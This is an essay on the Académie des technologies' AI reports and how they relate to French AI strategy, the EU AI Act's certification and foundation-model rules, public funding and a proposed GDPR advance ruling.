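# The Académie des technologies and French AI policy, from the Villani report to the Paris summit

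## The academy, its papers on AI and the policies they accompanied

The Académie des technologies is France's national academy for technology. It advises the government and informs public debate on subjects from energy to medicine, and it has produced several papers on artificial intelligence since 2017. Over the same period, France wrote and revised a national AI strategy, helped negotiate the European Union's AI Act (which regulates AI systems sold or used in the Union), and hosted an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025. The academy's recommendations resemble the government's decisions on several points. This could have more than one explanation, and telling them apart requires some knowledge of what the academy is, what it wrote and when.

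### The academy and its votes

Jacques-Louis Lions, a mathematician and then president of the Académie des sciences, proposed an academy for technology in 1997, and the Académie des technologies was founded in December 2000. The two academies are easy to confuse, and some scientists belong to both, but each elects its own members and publishes in its own name. Cédric Villani, the mathematician and member of parliament whose 2018 report was the basis of the first national AI strategy, belongs to the Académie des sciences and is not listed as a member of the Académie des technologies.

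The Académie des technologies has legally been a public establishment since 2007. It describes itself in its brochure as independent, under the supervision of the ministry of higher education and research and the protection of the President of the Republic. It receives a state grant, and two public research bodies, the CNRS and the CEA, lend it staff. Its claim to independence rests on its members, who co-opt new members, choose the officers and vote on publications. The academy's *Rapport d'activité 2025* lists 389 members, ten more than its *Rapport d'activité 2024*. Many are senior people from industry and public research. The eighteen who joined in 2025 included a vice-president of Saint-Gobain, the president of the natural history museum and a former minister.

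The Académie des technologies' reports and opinions state its position, while its communications and the transcripts of its thematic sessions do not bind it, according to a notice at the back of its *Renouveau de l'Intelligence artificielle et de l'apprentissage automatique* (2018). A working group drafts each report (*rapport*), a quality committee examines it and the full assembly votes on it. Opinions (*avis*), which the academy issues at the request of a public authority or on its own initiative in response to current events, also go to a vote. Communications go through the quality committee and a debate, but no vote. A July 2017 opinion on a robotics strategy for French industry therefore gives the academy's position, while a 2015 communication on military robotics gives only its authors' views. The transcripts record what individual speakers said, and some of those speakers are from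 outside the academy.

### Five papers on AI

The academy's main texts on AI, in order of date, are these:

- **Note to the President of the Republic, 13 June 2017.** The academy urged the development of "predictive and prescriptive" computing, by which it meant high-performance computing combined with AI.
- ***Renouveau de l'Intelligence artificielle et de l'apprentissage automatique*, report, March 2018.** It explains to companies and officials what AI methods can do and what a company needs in order to use them, and ends with recommendations, of which the academy ranked certification first.
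- ***Prouesses et limites de l'imitation artificielle de langages*, opinion, April 2023.** The academy assessed the strengths and limits of conversational agents such as ChatGPT, which was then a few months old.
- ***Faire de la confiance dans l'IA un différenciateur*, opinion, 2023.** Its subject is trust as a competitive advantage, to be gained by joining data to the knowledge of each trade. The Académie des technologies lists it in its 2023 activity report without a month.
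- **Report on misinformation, December 2024.** It deals with false information and the part that AI plays in it.

The status of the 2017 note is the least clear. It is not among the fifteen opinions listed at the back of the 2018 report, though the robotics opinion from the month after the note is. This uncertainty matters little in practice, because the 2018 report adopted the note's call for a testing and validation centre for each field of application, and the assembly voted on that report.

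The academy's commission on information technology began work on the 2018 report in 2015 and heard experts from January 2016 to March 2018. During those two years of hearings, the government changed and France started its AI policy twice.

### The policies

| Date | Step | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | France IA | Working groups of officials, researchers and companies; the government presented the resulting strategy on 21 March 2017 |
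| September 2017 to March 2018 | Villani report | Report to the prime minister, and basis of the first national AI strategy |
| 2021; 2023–2025 | Second phase of the strategy | The government announced it in 2021; the Cour des comptes, the state auditor, dates it 2023–2025 |
| April 2021 to July 2024 | AI Act | The European Commission proposed the regulation in 2021; the Union published the final text in 2024 |
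| September 2023 to March 2024 | AI Commission | Government-appointed commission under Philippe Aghion and Anne Bouverot |
| 10–11 February 2025 | AI Action Summit | International meeting in Paris |

France IA is the least known of these, and the one with which the academy associated itself most openly. *Anticiper les impacts économiques et sociaux de l'intelligence artificielle* (Hindi and Janin, 2017), the report of one of France IA's working groups, describes how the exercise ran. Two secretaries of state requested it, and the working groups, each led jointly by an official and a private-sector representative, had two months. The strategy came out a few weeks before a presidential election, and the next government commissioned a new one from Villani.

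France IA, the older government exercise, influenced the academy's 2018 report. The academy still presented its work as a continuation of France IA (whose report it once misdates to 2016), and the first heading of its recommendations is a call to support the promotional effort that France IA had begun.

Villani built on France IA too. In the foreword to Villani (2018), he names it first among his team's starting points, ahead of a report by OPECST, parliament's office for assessing science and technology. Three of the four rapporteurs who worked with Hindi and Janin on France IA (Charly Berthet, Anne-Charlotte Cornut and François Levin) later joined Villani's seven-person team. These links are enough to explain similarities between the 2017 and 2018 strategies, without the influence of an outside adviser.

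### Influence, convergence and shared people

The academy's advice and government policy can be related in three ways. *Influence* means that the advice reached decision-makers before they decided, and that something in the decision came from that advice and not from elsewhere. *Convergence* means that the academy and the government reached the same view, often because both had read the same reports and listened to the same experts, and that there is no evidence that either took it from the other. *Shared people* means that someone belonged both to the academy and to the body that made or prepared the policy.

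The best direct evidence of the Académie des technologies' influence is a single line in the closing pages of the Villani report, which lists the academy among those that sent contributions to the mission. The report also lists the people the mission heard, and nobody appears there under the academy's name.

That line proves that the academy's contribution reached the mission, but not that it had any effect. A footnote in the academy's own report shows why an effect is hard to prove. In it, the Académie des technologies traces its call for testing and validation centres to the June 2017 note, then adds that two other bodies had recommended something similar: the CGEIET, an advisory council of the economy ministry, in a 2016 report by Ilarion Pavel and Jacques Serris, and IRT SystemX, a technology research institute, in its advice to the Villani mission. Serris and IRT SystemX are both in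 Villani's list of contributions, alongside the academy, so the mission could have met the idea through any of the three. It is also not certain that the academy had the idea first, since it heard Serris in June 2017, the month of the note, and in 2018 expressly adopted his report's proposals on testing and auditing algorithms.

Neither the academy's report nor Villani's can have shaped the other in its published form. A typesetting stamp on the pages of the academy's report reads 27 March 2018, 15:54. Villani's mission had ended on 8 March, and his report came out on 28 March. But the academy's report carries a 2017 copyright line, so much of it may have existed in draft while the mission was still at work. The academy was certainly following the mission, since its report mentions the mission in one footnote and a book that Villani had recommended in another. If the academy influenced the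 Villani report, it did so through its contribution, the 2017 note or conversation.

It is much easier to show that the academy and Villani agreed than that either influenced the other. The academy reviewed five recent reports (from Inria, the White House, France IA, OPECST and the CGEIET) and listed the points they all shared: AI matters for competitiveness, it needs large datasets, people at every level need training, and an ecosystem of firms and laboratories has to grow around it. Two of those reports were also among Villani's starting points. Both the academy and Villani's mission heard from Patrick Albert, Francis Bach, Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, Bernard Ourghanlian of Microsoft and Michèle Sebag. Their agreement on data or training is poor evidence that either persuaded the other, because nearly everyone in French AI held the same views in 2017. An unusual recommendation made by both would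 be stronger evidence.

The French Artificial Intelligence Commission's *AI* (2024) gives readers less to check, because its table of contents lists a three-page chapter on method but no bibliography and no annex naming the people it heard. The firmest link between the academy and the Commission is through their members.

The prime minister, Élisabeth Borne, announced the Commission in September 2023, and it gave its report to the President on 13 March 2024, according to *Report « IA : notre ambition pour la France »*, a notice by CASD, a French centre for secure data access. Besides the two chairs, its fifteen members included Yann LeCun of Meta, Arthur Mensch of the start-up Mistral AI and the former digital minister Cédric O. Four of the fifteen are on the academy's 2025 membership list. The table gives their dates and those of Thierry Breton, who held the relevant post in Brussels.

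| Person | Role in policy | Election to the academy |
|---|---|---|
| Anne Bouverot | Co-chair of the AI Commission, 2023–2024; the President's special envoy for the Paris summit, 2025 | 2024 |
| Joëlle Barral | Member of the AI Commission | 2025 |
| Bernard Charlès | Member of the AI Commission | Before 2024 |
| Luc Julia | Spoke to the Villani mission for Samsung; member of the AI Commission | Before 2024 |
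| Thierry Breton | European commissioner for the internal market, 2019–2024, with the AI Act in his portfolio | Before 2024 |

The academy elected Bouverot in 2024, when she was already co-chair of the Commission, so the government did not choose her as an academician. The academy's activity report does not give the month of her election. Her membership overlapped with the Commission's work only if she was elected in the first ten weeks of the year. She was probably elected later, since the academy received its 2025 intake at a ceremony in March 2026, which suggests that it holds elections towards the end of the year. If so, she was not yet a member when she and Aghion presented their conclusions to parliament on 26 March 2024, at a hearing announced by the Sénat (2024). She was a member by 5 February 2025, when she appeared before deputies as the President's envoy for the summit (Assemblée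 nationale, *Compte rendu n° 31*, 2025).

Barral, who directs AI research at Google DeepMind, joined a year after the Commission had finished. She and Bouverot both held their policy roles before they entered the academy, so their membership is not evidence that the academy influenced the Commission. The academy listed Bouverot's fields as the impact, regulation, ethics and strategy of AI, which closely match the Commission's work. Charlès, then head of the software company Dassault Systèmes, and Julia were already academicians when the Commission reported, since both were on the academy's list by the end of 2024 but neither belonged to that year's intake.

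Two of the fifteen members could have brought the academy's views to the discussions, but nothing obliged them to. Academicians have no mandate from the academy when they sit on other bodies, and a member may have voted against a given text or never read it. Eight of the people heard for the Villani report are academicians today, but they came as representatives of Orange, Thales, Samsung, Dassault Systèmes, the CNRS and other employers. At least one of them, Jean-Philippe Vert, joined the academy only in 2024. Because the academy has nearly 400 prominent technologists as members, its membership will overlap with that of almost any technology commission a French government appoints, whether or not anyone on the commission takes the academy's advice.

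Shared membership does mean that someone on the policy side could easily have known what the academy thought, and that the academy could have known what was in preparation. For example, the academy heard Sebag in July 2017, and the Villani mission heard her too. In 2003 she had founded a research team with Marc Schoenauer, who sat on Villani's team. Ideas could have passed through such a link in either direction without appearing in any bibliography.

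Breton held the most powerful position of the five, since he was responsible for the internal market when the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The activity reports show that he joined the academy before 2024, but not whether he was already a member when the proposal appeared. Even if he was, his membership would show only that he had access to the academy's 2018 report. Evidence that he or his staff used it would have to come from the text of the regulation or the record of its drafting.

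## Certifying AI systems: the academy's main demand and the EU AI Act

The academy called certification its most important recommendation in 2018, and the AI Act later imposed a formal check on high-risk AI systems. Any influence the academy had on policy should be easiest to see here. But people often confuse certification with three related activities, and what the academy recommended differs slightly from what the Act requires.

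A program that sorts job applications, for example, could go through four kinds of checks. A benchmark evaluation runs it on a fixed set of test cases and produces a score, such as how often it agrees with experienced recruiters. An audit examines a particular question, such as whether the program ranks women below equally qualified men, and produces findings. Certification is a formal finding, by a competent body, that the program and the process that built it meet a stated standard. Conformity assessment is the check that the AI Act requires the program to pass before anyone sells or uses it, and the maker often carries it out itself. Evaluations and audits can supply evidence for a certificate, but a high score isn't enough on its own, because someone still has to decide what score is good enough and whether the test cases resemble real use.

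### Why certify the process

The Académie des technologies wanted to certify "intelligent and/or autonomous processes" that use AI methods, not only the finished program. It gave two reasons.

Learning algorithms do not always behave deterministically, so the same training procedure can produce different systems. Neural networks trained with shorter or longer number formats give different results, and one expert who spoke to the academy knew of a training algorithm that stopped converging when engineers moved it to a graphics processor. An inspector who tests one version of a system therefore cannot assume that the next will behave the same way.

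The other reason is that the data may not cover every situation the system will meet. A model with too many parameters for its data can fit those data very well and still have no predictive value. The academy added that deep-learning systems could not judge their own errors. They might make fewer mistakes than a person, but the mistakes could be spectacular.

The academy concluded from this that a certifier must follow the whole chain: collecting and preparing data, choosing methods, integrating the software, training, validation and use. It thought data preparation and validation were harder than the technical steps between them. The certifier would judge the chain against an "auditable purpose" (*finalité auditable*). The academy did not define this term closely, but it seems to mean that the developer states what the system is for, precisely enough for an outsider to check whether the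 data, the training and the results serve that purpose. The outsider would not have to explain every decision the system made, which was difficult with neural networks.

The academy proposed test and validation centres to carry out such checks, one for each field of application, with datasets, computing power and experts in that field. The centres would bring together manufacturers and researchers, first in France and then across Europe. The academy cited the German car industry as an example.

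The argument for looking beyond the finished product is sound, but a careful team can follow every step and still build a system that fails. The centres matter so much to the scheme because they would test results as well as paperwork. The academy left much undecided, including who would issue the certificates, what the pass mark would be and how long a certificate would last after retraining. It acknowledged that certifying control over these systems was at the limit of current knowledge, and that the methods would have to develop along with AI.

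### Earlier and parallel proposals

The academy acknowledged that others had proposed something like its test centres. *Modalités de régulation des algorithmes de traitement des contenus* (Pavel and Serris, 2016) advised the secretary of state for digital affairs on the algorithms that rank, filter and recommend content online. It described a case that shows how little an inspector can prove from results alone. The DGCCRF, the state's consumer-protection and anti-fraud directorate, had investigated a website that ranked tourist establishments. Its investigators collected the public data, applied the site's published criteria and varied the uncertain ones, but never reproduced the ranking. The company replied that its algorithm also counted the age of reviews and calculated to sixteen decimal places. The investigators had demonstrated an anomaly without finding its cause, so the authorities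 could pursue the company for misleading commercial practices only if they added other evidence.

Pavel and Serris proposed a shared scientific platform where researchers would develop tools for testing algorithms, and a unit of about six people at the DGCCRF to carry out technical checks. They said explicitly that they were not proposing new regulation for algorithms. The academy listed certification among Pavel and Serris's recommendations, but it is not one of the five they made. They discussed it elsewhere, as a likely need if algorithms became ordinary open-source components, and considered existing practice to be at an early stage. They also wanted a single platform, while the academy wanted a centre for each field. The academy seems to have taken the idea of public testing and the concern with purpose from them, and to have made certification the top priority itself.

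IRT SystemX, a technology research institute, made a proposal to the Villani mission that was closer to the academy's. According to the academy's footnote, the institute recommended collaborative technology platforms for each field and work on validating critical systems that contain AI. The government later put SystemX in charge of a programme with much the same aim.

### From audit to "trustworthy AI"

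The Villani report concentrated on audit. Its table of contents has headings on opening the black box, auditing AI, evaluation by citizens and research on explainability, but none on certification. The report proposed a body of sworn public experts who could examine algorithms and data, for instance during a court case or a regulator's investigation. These experts would mostly act after someone had complained. The academy instead wanted a finding about the system and its development.

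The national strategy included certification. The Ministère de l'Économie's *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2021) defines trustworthy AI as technologies that will make it possible to evaluate, audit and certify algorithms, so that they are no longer black boxes. In the foreword, ministers present this as an aim of the strategy's first phase and say Villani's mission directly inspired the plan. The strategy sets aside €226 million of the second phase's €2,137 million for trustworthy AI, with €111 million coming from public money, €105 million from companies and €10 million from European funds.

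The largest project was Confiance.ai, which began work in January 2021. It belonged to a state innovation challenge whose title promised to secure, make reliable and certify AI-based systems. The launch announcement, *Programme « Confiance.ai »* (2021), gives a budget of €45 million for 2021 to 2024, of which the state provided €30 million. There were thirteen partners:

- nine companies: Air Liquide, Airbus, Atos, Naval Group, Renault, Safran, Sopra Steria, Thales and Valeo;
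- four research bodies: the CEA, Inria, IRT Saint Exupéry and IRT SystemX, which set up and ran the programme.

The partners planned to commit more than 300 full-time-equivalent staff at Saclay and Toulouse. They set out to build a platform of software tools for designing, validating and maintaining AI in critical products, those whose failure could seriously harm people or property. They also intended the work to provide a technical framework for the European regulation, which the Commission had proposed in April 2021, about ten weeks before the launch.

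Confiance.ai shares the academy's interest in the whole development process, but it built tools for manufacturers, who made up most of its partners, rather than test and validation centres. It worked across industries and did not set up an independent body to certify the manufacturers' products. Its origins can also be traced more clearly to SystemX, which had advised Villani on validating critical systems and then managed the programme.

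The programme has a successor, the European Trustworthy AI Association. According to SystemX's *Artificial Intelligence*, industrial companies led by SystemX founded the association, which offers open-source methods and tools for engineering AI systems that comply with regulations. This is evidence that the work continued after its grant ended, but showing that the resulting products fail less often would require comparing them with similar products built without the tools.

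Two other initiatives came closer to what the academy had asked for. In 2021 the LNE, the state's measurement and testing laboratory, began to certify the processes by which companies design, develop, evaluate and maintain AI. The Ministère de l'Économie also planned French participation in several European testing and experimentation facilities for AI, which the European Union organised into separate networks for health, manufacturing, farming and cities. Both initiatives match the 2018 recommendation well, but that alone does not show that anyone took the idea from the academy.

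Trust was already government policy when the academy published its 2023 opinion on trust as a competitive advantage. The partners in Confiance.ai had made a similar argument about competitiveness two years earlier. The academy was therefore joining the government's argument, or at most reinforcing it.

Since then the state has put more effort into evaluation. The AI Commission of 2024 wanted France to be able to evaluate AI models itself. In January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit, the government created INESIA, the national institute for the evaluation and security of AI. It is a network, without legal personality, of the LNE, Inria, the cybersecurity agency ANSSI and PEReN, a government team of digital-platform specialists. INESIA studies the performance and risks of models and supports the authorities that apply the rules. It does not issue the certificates the academy had in mind.

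### The AI Act's high-risk route

The AI Act classifies systems mainly by use. A system is high-risk if it is part of certain products that already need an independent safety check, such as many medical devices, or if it serves a listed use, such as hiring, credit scoring or marking exams. The maker of a high-risk system must manage the risks, control the quality of the data, document and log the system's operation, and design it so that people can oversee it. The system must also be accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose.

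The Act sets no threshold for how accurate a hiring program or a scanner must be. Harmonised standards are meant to supply that detail. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write them at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a standard's reference, the law presumes that a maker who follows the standard meets the requirements it covers. The standards are voluntary, but a company that doesn't follow them has to prove compliance some other way. The Académie des technologies had made a similar proposal, asking industry, scientists and users to develop auditable standards together.

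The academy's demand and the AI Act differ on who checks AI systems. For most uses on the Act's high-risk list, including hiring, the maker carries out the conformity assessment itself. Products such as medical devices are assessed by a notified body, an independent organisation authorised by a member state. Only assessment by a notified body looks much like certification in the academy's sense.

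European product law is enough to explain why the Act resembles the academy's 2018 report. Since the 1980s, the European Union has regulated products through general legal requirements, detailed standards and conformity assessment, and the Commission extended this method to AI. Anyone who began from European product law would have arrived at most of the same features.

### The dispute over foundation models

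In its 2021 proposal, the Commission assumed that each AI system has an intended purpose. Large language models did not fit this assumption because the same model can do tasks as different as drafting a contract and writing software. In June 2023, the European Parliament voted to add duties for the makers of what negotiators then called foundation models. France, Germany and Italy resisted these duties in November.

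In a joint paper, the three governments argued that the risk lies in how people use AI, not in the underlying technology. They feared that binding rules for models would burden young European companies before they could compete with American ones. They proposed codes of conduct instead, under which developers would publish a model card (a short document on a model's abilities, limits and tests) and face no penalties at first.

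Mistral AI, founded in Paris that spring, was the company the French government most wanted to protect. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued publicly that the law should regulate products, not models. Cédric O, the former digital minister, was a shareholder in Mistral and advised it. Both men were members of the AI Commission the government had just appointed. They had easy access to ministers, but the government had its own industrial reasons for the position, and it is hard to say how much the company influenced it.

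Parliament's negotiators objected that voluntary codes would be too weak for the most powerful models. There was also a practical objection, which seems to me stronger than the French argument allows. If the law regulates only uses, a small company that builds a product on someone else's model has to answer for training data it has never seen and faults it cannot repair. Exempting the model's maker then shifts responsibility to its customers, many of them European start-ups.

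In the December 2023 compromise, France won lighter duties for most models, but the duties remained binding instead of being left to self-regulation. Makers of what the final text calls general-purpose models must document them, give information to companies that build on them, respect copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Makers of open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. Makers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes such risk when training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations.

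The academy has no known published position on this dispute. Its April 2023 opinion on conversational agents predates it, and its opinion on trust, judging by the title, concerns competitiveness and industrial knowledge. The views of individual academicians, such as Thierry Breton, cannot be taken as the academy's. Breton, the commissioner responsible for the Act, defended binding rules for the most powerful models against his own country's government.

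### The timetable in late 2026

The Act entered into force in August 2024 and was to apply in stages. The harmonised standards fell behind schedule, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the duties for high-risk systems until supporting standards and guidance were ready, with a final deadline for each group of systems. Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates and provisionally agreed on them in May 2026.

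| Duties | Date in the 2024 Act | Date under the 2026 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses of AI | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models | August 2025; August 2027 for models already on the market | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses on the list, such as hiring | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |

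The Commission's power to fine makers of general-purpose models dates from August 2026. Binding duties applied to these models well before they applied to most high-risk uses, the reverse of the order the French government wanted in 2023.

### A lung-scan system under both schemes

Suppose a company builds a system that marks possible tumours on chest scans for a radiologist to review. Under the academy's scheme, the company would first state which patients and scanners the system is meant for, what size of tumour it should mark, and whether a doctor always looks at the scan as well. The certifier would then check where the training scans came from, who labelled them and whether the company kept its test patients separate from its training patients. A centre for medical imaging would run the system on scans from other hospitals. If the system missed tumours on an older type of scanner, the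 company could collect more data or narrow the stated purpose. The certifier would also look at the system in use, since a radiologist who trusts it too much may stop searching the rest of the image.

Under the AI Act, the system would normally be high-risk, because European law on medical devices requires a notified body to check most diagnostic software. The company would document its risks, data, tests and instructions for doctors. The notified body would check the system against both the AI and the medical requirements, and could run its own tests if it found the company's inadequate. After approval, the company would attach the CE mark, monitor the system in hospitals and seek a new assessment for any substantial change that the first had not covered. This route may change, since the Commission proposed in December 2025 to apply the Act's requirements to medical devices mainly through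 later rules for that sector.

For a product like this, the company would have to provide much the same evidence under both schemes. The Act has legal force and sets out the company's obligations after the sale. The academy's scheme would give the certifier access to a specialised centre with its own scans, which the Act does not guarantee. Without independent data, a notified body depends heavily on tests that the company designed.

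### When a model has no single purpose

The company might then add a general-purpose language model to draft the radiologist's report. The model's maker did not train it for radiology, and lawyers and schoolchildren may be using the same model, so it has no specific purpose to be certified against. The academy's scheme could still cover the report-writing system, whose purpose is clear, but the process the academy wanted to examine from end to end would now be split between the company that chose the training data and the company that chose the use.

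The Académie des technologies had seen an early form of this, mentioning in a footnote that Google was making parts of its trained image-recognition networks available for other teams to adapt to industrial problems. But it treated this practice as compatible with a future of specialised AI. Its experts said that AI was moving towards many approaches, each suited to one field, and the researcher Francis Bach told it that there was no universal artificial intelligence. That assumption supported having a test centre for every field, which makes less sense for a model that works in all of them.

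The 2018 recommendation can therefore support either side of the 2023 dispute. Its emphasis on purpose favours the French government's view that rules should depend on how a system is used. But it also covers the whole process, beginning with data collection, which favours Parliament's view because only the model's maker can account for that part.

The AI Act addresses this problem by dividing duties between the seller of a system and the maker of the underlying model. The company that sells the radiology system is responsible for its medical use, and the model's maker must give it enough information to meet that responsibility. The maker of a model with systemic risk must also evaluate the model itself, without waiting to learn how customers will use it. The Commission can check that evaluation, but no notified body approves a general-purpose model before its release. A code of practice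 from July 2025, which Mistral agreed to sign, describes how makers can meet their duties. Evaluators such as INESIA can test for particular dangers, for example whether a model helps with cyberattacks. They can report what they found under the conditions they tested, but this does not certify that the model is fit for every use.

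## Money, computing power, data and skills

Beyond certification, the academy's 2018 report is mostly about what French companies and laboratories need in order to use AI well. The national strategies address the same needs, and tend to justify the spending by three aims that are easily confused: competitiveness, mastery of the technology and technological sovereignty. Suppose a French maker of car parts wants cameras that spot faulty pieces. If it rents an American inspection service that works, it becomes more competitive. If its own engineers can build and adapt such a system, it has mastery of the technology. If it could carry on after the American supplier doubled its prices or withdrew, it would have technological sovereignty, at least for that task. A subsidy for renting the American service would therefore improve competitiveness but not sovereignty.

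The Académie des technologies gave priority to French companies and researchers mastering AI methods, for both strategic and commercial reasons. It mentioned sovereignty only later, alongside competitiveness, in its recommendations. Villani gave sovereignty more weight, warning that the countries leading in AI would capture much of the value and also control the systems on which others depended. The second phase of the strategy focused on competitiveness, promising to turn scientific potential into economic success. The 2024 AI Commission combined sovereignty and competitiveness, fearing both a loss of control and economic decline. The investments announced at the Paris summit are mostly for locating data centres in France, but these can still be foreign-owned and run foreign models.

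### The academy's case in 2018

The Académie des technologies wrote that France and Europe were behind the United States and China in AI, though it admitted that the point was disputed. French research was excellent, many of the best contributors in America were French expatriates, and Scikit-learn, a free software library with French origins, was among the most influential in machine learning. The lag showed in the size of the companies using AI, their computing power, their data and their teams. The academy thought this lag would be hard to make up because skill in AI comes from accumulated practice. It therefore judged that an AI plan was "probably" necessary at both national and European level and borrowed the phrase "Apollo programme" from one of its experts, but it did not say how much money the plan would need.

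The academy complained that Europe favoured large research projects with visible results, and that this expensive research was not always effective. It said some topics lost their funding when projects ended, and others never got any because officials had come to detest spreading money thinly. It wanted more funding, spread over more subjects.

The academy also wanted centres of excellence large enough to compete with Google and Facebook for staff. Several experts had watched their best students leave for American companies, often for at least ten times the salary. But some experts feared that large centres would concentrate research on a few approaches, which the academy had just criticised. The academy conceded in a footnote that France would need to combine size with diversity, but did not explain how to divide a limited budget between them.

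Engineers train a system, examine its errors, change the settings and train it again. Practitioners told the academy that they rarely allowed more than a week for each round and chose methods that fit that limit. Graphics processors could cut computing time by a factor of a hundred to a thousand, so a team that had them could try far more ideas in a year.

The academy recommended that companies treat data infrastructure as a long-term investment and run small AI projects alongside it, each with a budget they could afford to lose. It saw little sense in a detailed business case when nobody could predict which project would pay off.

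### Five sets of proposals

| | Academy, 2018 | Villani report, 2018 | Strategy, second phase | AI Commission, 2024 | Summit investment pledges, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | French and European investment plan, no sum given | Public purchasing to support European industry; four priority sectors | €1.5bn of state money announced, later about €1.06bn | About €5bn of public money a year for five years; a €10bn public-private fund | €109bn, mainly private |
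| Computing | Access to fast, specialised machines | A supercomputer for research and negotiated access to a private cloud | Larger national supercomputer | Make France a major centre of computing | The main object of the pledges |
| Data | Standards based on purpose of use, with an advance ruling | Pooling between companies; case-by-case opening of private data | European alliance on language data | Fewer prior authorisations for health data | Not a main object |
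| Talent | Centres of excellence; staff exchanges with industry | Three times as many people trained; better early careers | Nine research and training clusters | AI in all higher education; freer rules for public researchers | Not a main object |
| Adoption by firms | Small projects with a limited possible loss | Shared platforms for each sector | €10m | Negotiation with employees over the use of AI | Not a main object |

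All five asked for more computing power. They differ most on data, where only the academy asked for an exemption from ordinary law.

### What the state announced and what it paid

In public funding, ministers announce a sum, officials plan a budget, the state commits money to particular recipients, and then it pays them. According to the Cour des comptes' *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), the state planned €1,527 million for the first phase and committed €1,272 million. Research received €588 million, more than the €445 million planned. The money for the economy fell from €390 million to €114 million, and the state committed none of the €128 million intended for higher education below doctoral level. These figures are approximate because officials had great difficulty reconstructing them. The auditors could not establish a reliable figure for private contributions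 to the first phase.

In November 2021 the government announced €1.5 billion of state money for the second phase, but budget cuts reduced this to €1.055 billion before the phase started. By 30 June 2025 the state had committed €830 million and paid €289 million, the latter less than a fifth of the amount first announced. The Cour des comptes blamed slow starts. The state made its first commitments for the research clusters three years after ministers had announced the clusters.

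The Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle's *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (2025), a government dossier dated four days before the summit, put investment since 2018 at more than €2.5 billion, but commitments under the two phases had reached only about €2.1 billion by the following June. The higher figure may come from the planned budgets, which add up to slightly more than €2.5 billion, or it may also include other programmes. France 2030, the state's general investment plan, had committed a total of €3.4 billion to AI by the end of 2024.

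Most of the €109 billion that President Macron announced at the summit consists of private and foreign promises to build data centres over several years, including €30 billion to €50 billion from the United Arab Emirates and €20 billion from the Canadian investor Brookfield. In a written question to the Ministère de l'Économie, the deputy Antoine Valentin compared this figure with the auditors' findings. The comparison is fair as politics, but it sets a forecast of what investors will build against a record of what the state did. The €200 billion that the European Union hoped to mobilise, mentioned in the Assemblée nationale's committee on foreign affairs, was also a target, and private investors were expected to supply about three-quarters of it.

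### What the money bought

The clearest result is the supercomputer Jean Zay, which opened near Paris in 2019. It could do 16 million billion calculations a second (16 petaflops), compared with 200 petaflops for the American machine Summit. Extensions raised its capacity to 37 petaflops in 2022 and later to 126. Researchers who publish their work can generally use it for free. The Cour des comptes put demand for the extended machine at more than five times what it could supply. A much larger supercomputer, Alice Recoque, was due by the end of 2026.

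Computing power was not enough to produce a French ChatGPT. BigScience, an international project that used Jean Zay, built a language model called Bloom that performed similarly to OpenAI's GPT-3. The auditors judged it a scientific success, but found that it did not lead to a comparable product because no one had organised a group of companies and enough money to support it. Measured against the three aims, the project showed mastery but did little for competitiveness.

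To develop talent, the first phase created four interdisciplinary institutes with 150 research chairs. The second supports nine clusters with different specialities, which is one answer to the dispute over large centres. The clusters are meant to train about 100,000 people a year by 2030, up from 39,000 in 2023, and most attracted far more company money than the required 20 percent. But their grants pay mainly for temporary posts, and the state cut their term from seven years to five. The Cour des comptes also found that repeated calls for projects could fragment research and discourage long-term planning. The academy had complained instead of too much concentration, but it agreed with the auditors that French research funding was too short-term.

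France rose from thirteenth to fifth place in the Global AI Index, an international ranking, between September 2024 and September 2025. The second phase can explain little of this rise, since it had paid out so little by then. Earlier spending, private companies and changes in competing countries may all have contributed. The auditors gave more direct credit to the national coordinator, who responded quickly to generative AI in 2023 and met the founders of several companies before they had decided to set up in France.

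The second phase was supposed to promote AI adoption by ordinary companies, but only €10 million, about 1 percent of the budget, went to this. An earlier programme had paid for AI solutions to problems set by companies and public bodies, but they adopted only about one in ten of the results. The government's 2025 plan, *Osez l'IA*, is meant to increase adoption. It is based on the view that companies hold back because they do not see what AI could do for them or where to begin, and under it the government sends "ambassadors" around the country to advise them. The academy had given companies much the same practical advice seven years earlier.

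### An advance ruling on personal data

The academy's most unusual proposal concerned the GDPR, the European regulation on personal data that took effect in May 2018. Under the GDPR, an organisation that collects personal data must say what it will use them for, and may not later use them in a way incompatible with that purpose. The academy thought this rule unsuited to machine learning, in which developers often discover how they can use data only after many experiments. For instance, a telephone company might record customer calls to settle complaints and later realise that the recordings could be used to train an automatic assistant.

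The academy proposed instead that industry agree on standards for processes that use data. The auditable purpose from the academy's certification scheme would replace the purpose fixed when data are collected. A form of advance legal ruling, or *rescrit*, would then exempt those who followed the standards from the ordinary rules of the GDPR. The academy did not provide a draft of such a ruling and acknowledged that the wider subject needed more thought.

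The legal objection is that a *rescrit* cannot do this. It is best known from French tax law, where the administration tells a taxpayer in advance how it will apply a rule and is then bound by its answer. A *rescrit* interprets the rule but does not suspend it. The GDPR applies directly in every member state, so the French data-protection authority, the CNIL, cannot exempt a company from it, and the French parliament can do so only where the regulation leaves room. The Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights constrains even the European legislature, because it requires that personal data be processed "for specified purposes". Companies can already use approved codes of conduct and certificates to help show that they comply, but a certificate does not reduce their responsibility.

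Under a weaker version, which would be lawful and perhaps useful, the CNIL could confirm that a standard, properly followed, satisfies the GDPR. Companies would gain certainty, a large part of what they lacked. Guidance has achieved something close to this. The Cour des comptes describes the CNIL's practical advice on AI as widely used, and cites a December 2024 opinion in which the European data-protection authorities agreed that developers do not always need people's consent to train a model, because a "legitimate interest" can be enough under certain conditions. In 2025 a large American company began training on Europeans' personal data within these rules. The academy was right that the law created uncertainty, but the fear that it would prevent such training has proved exaggerated.

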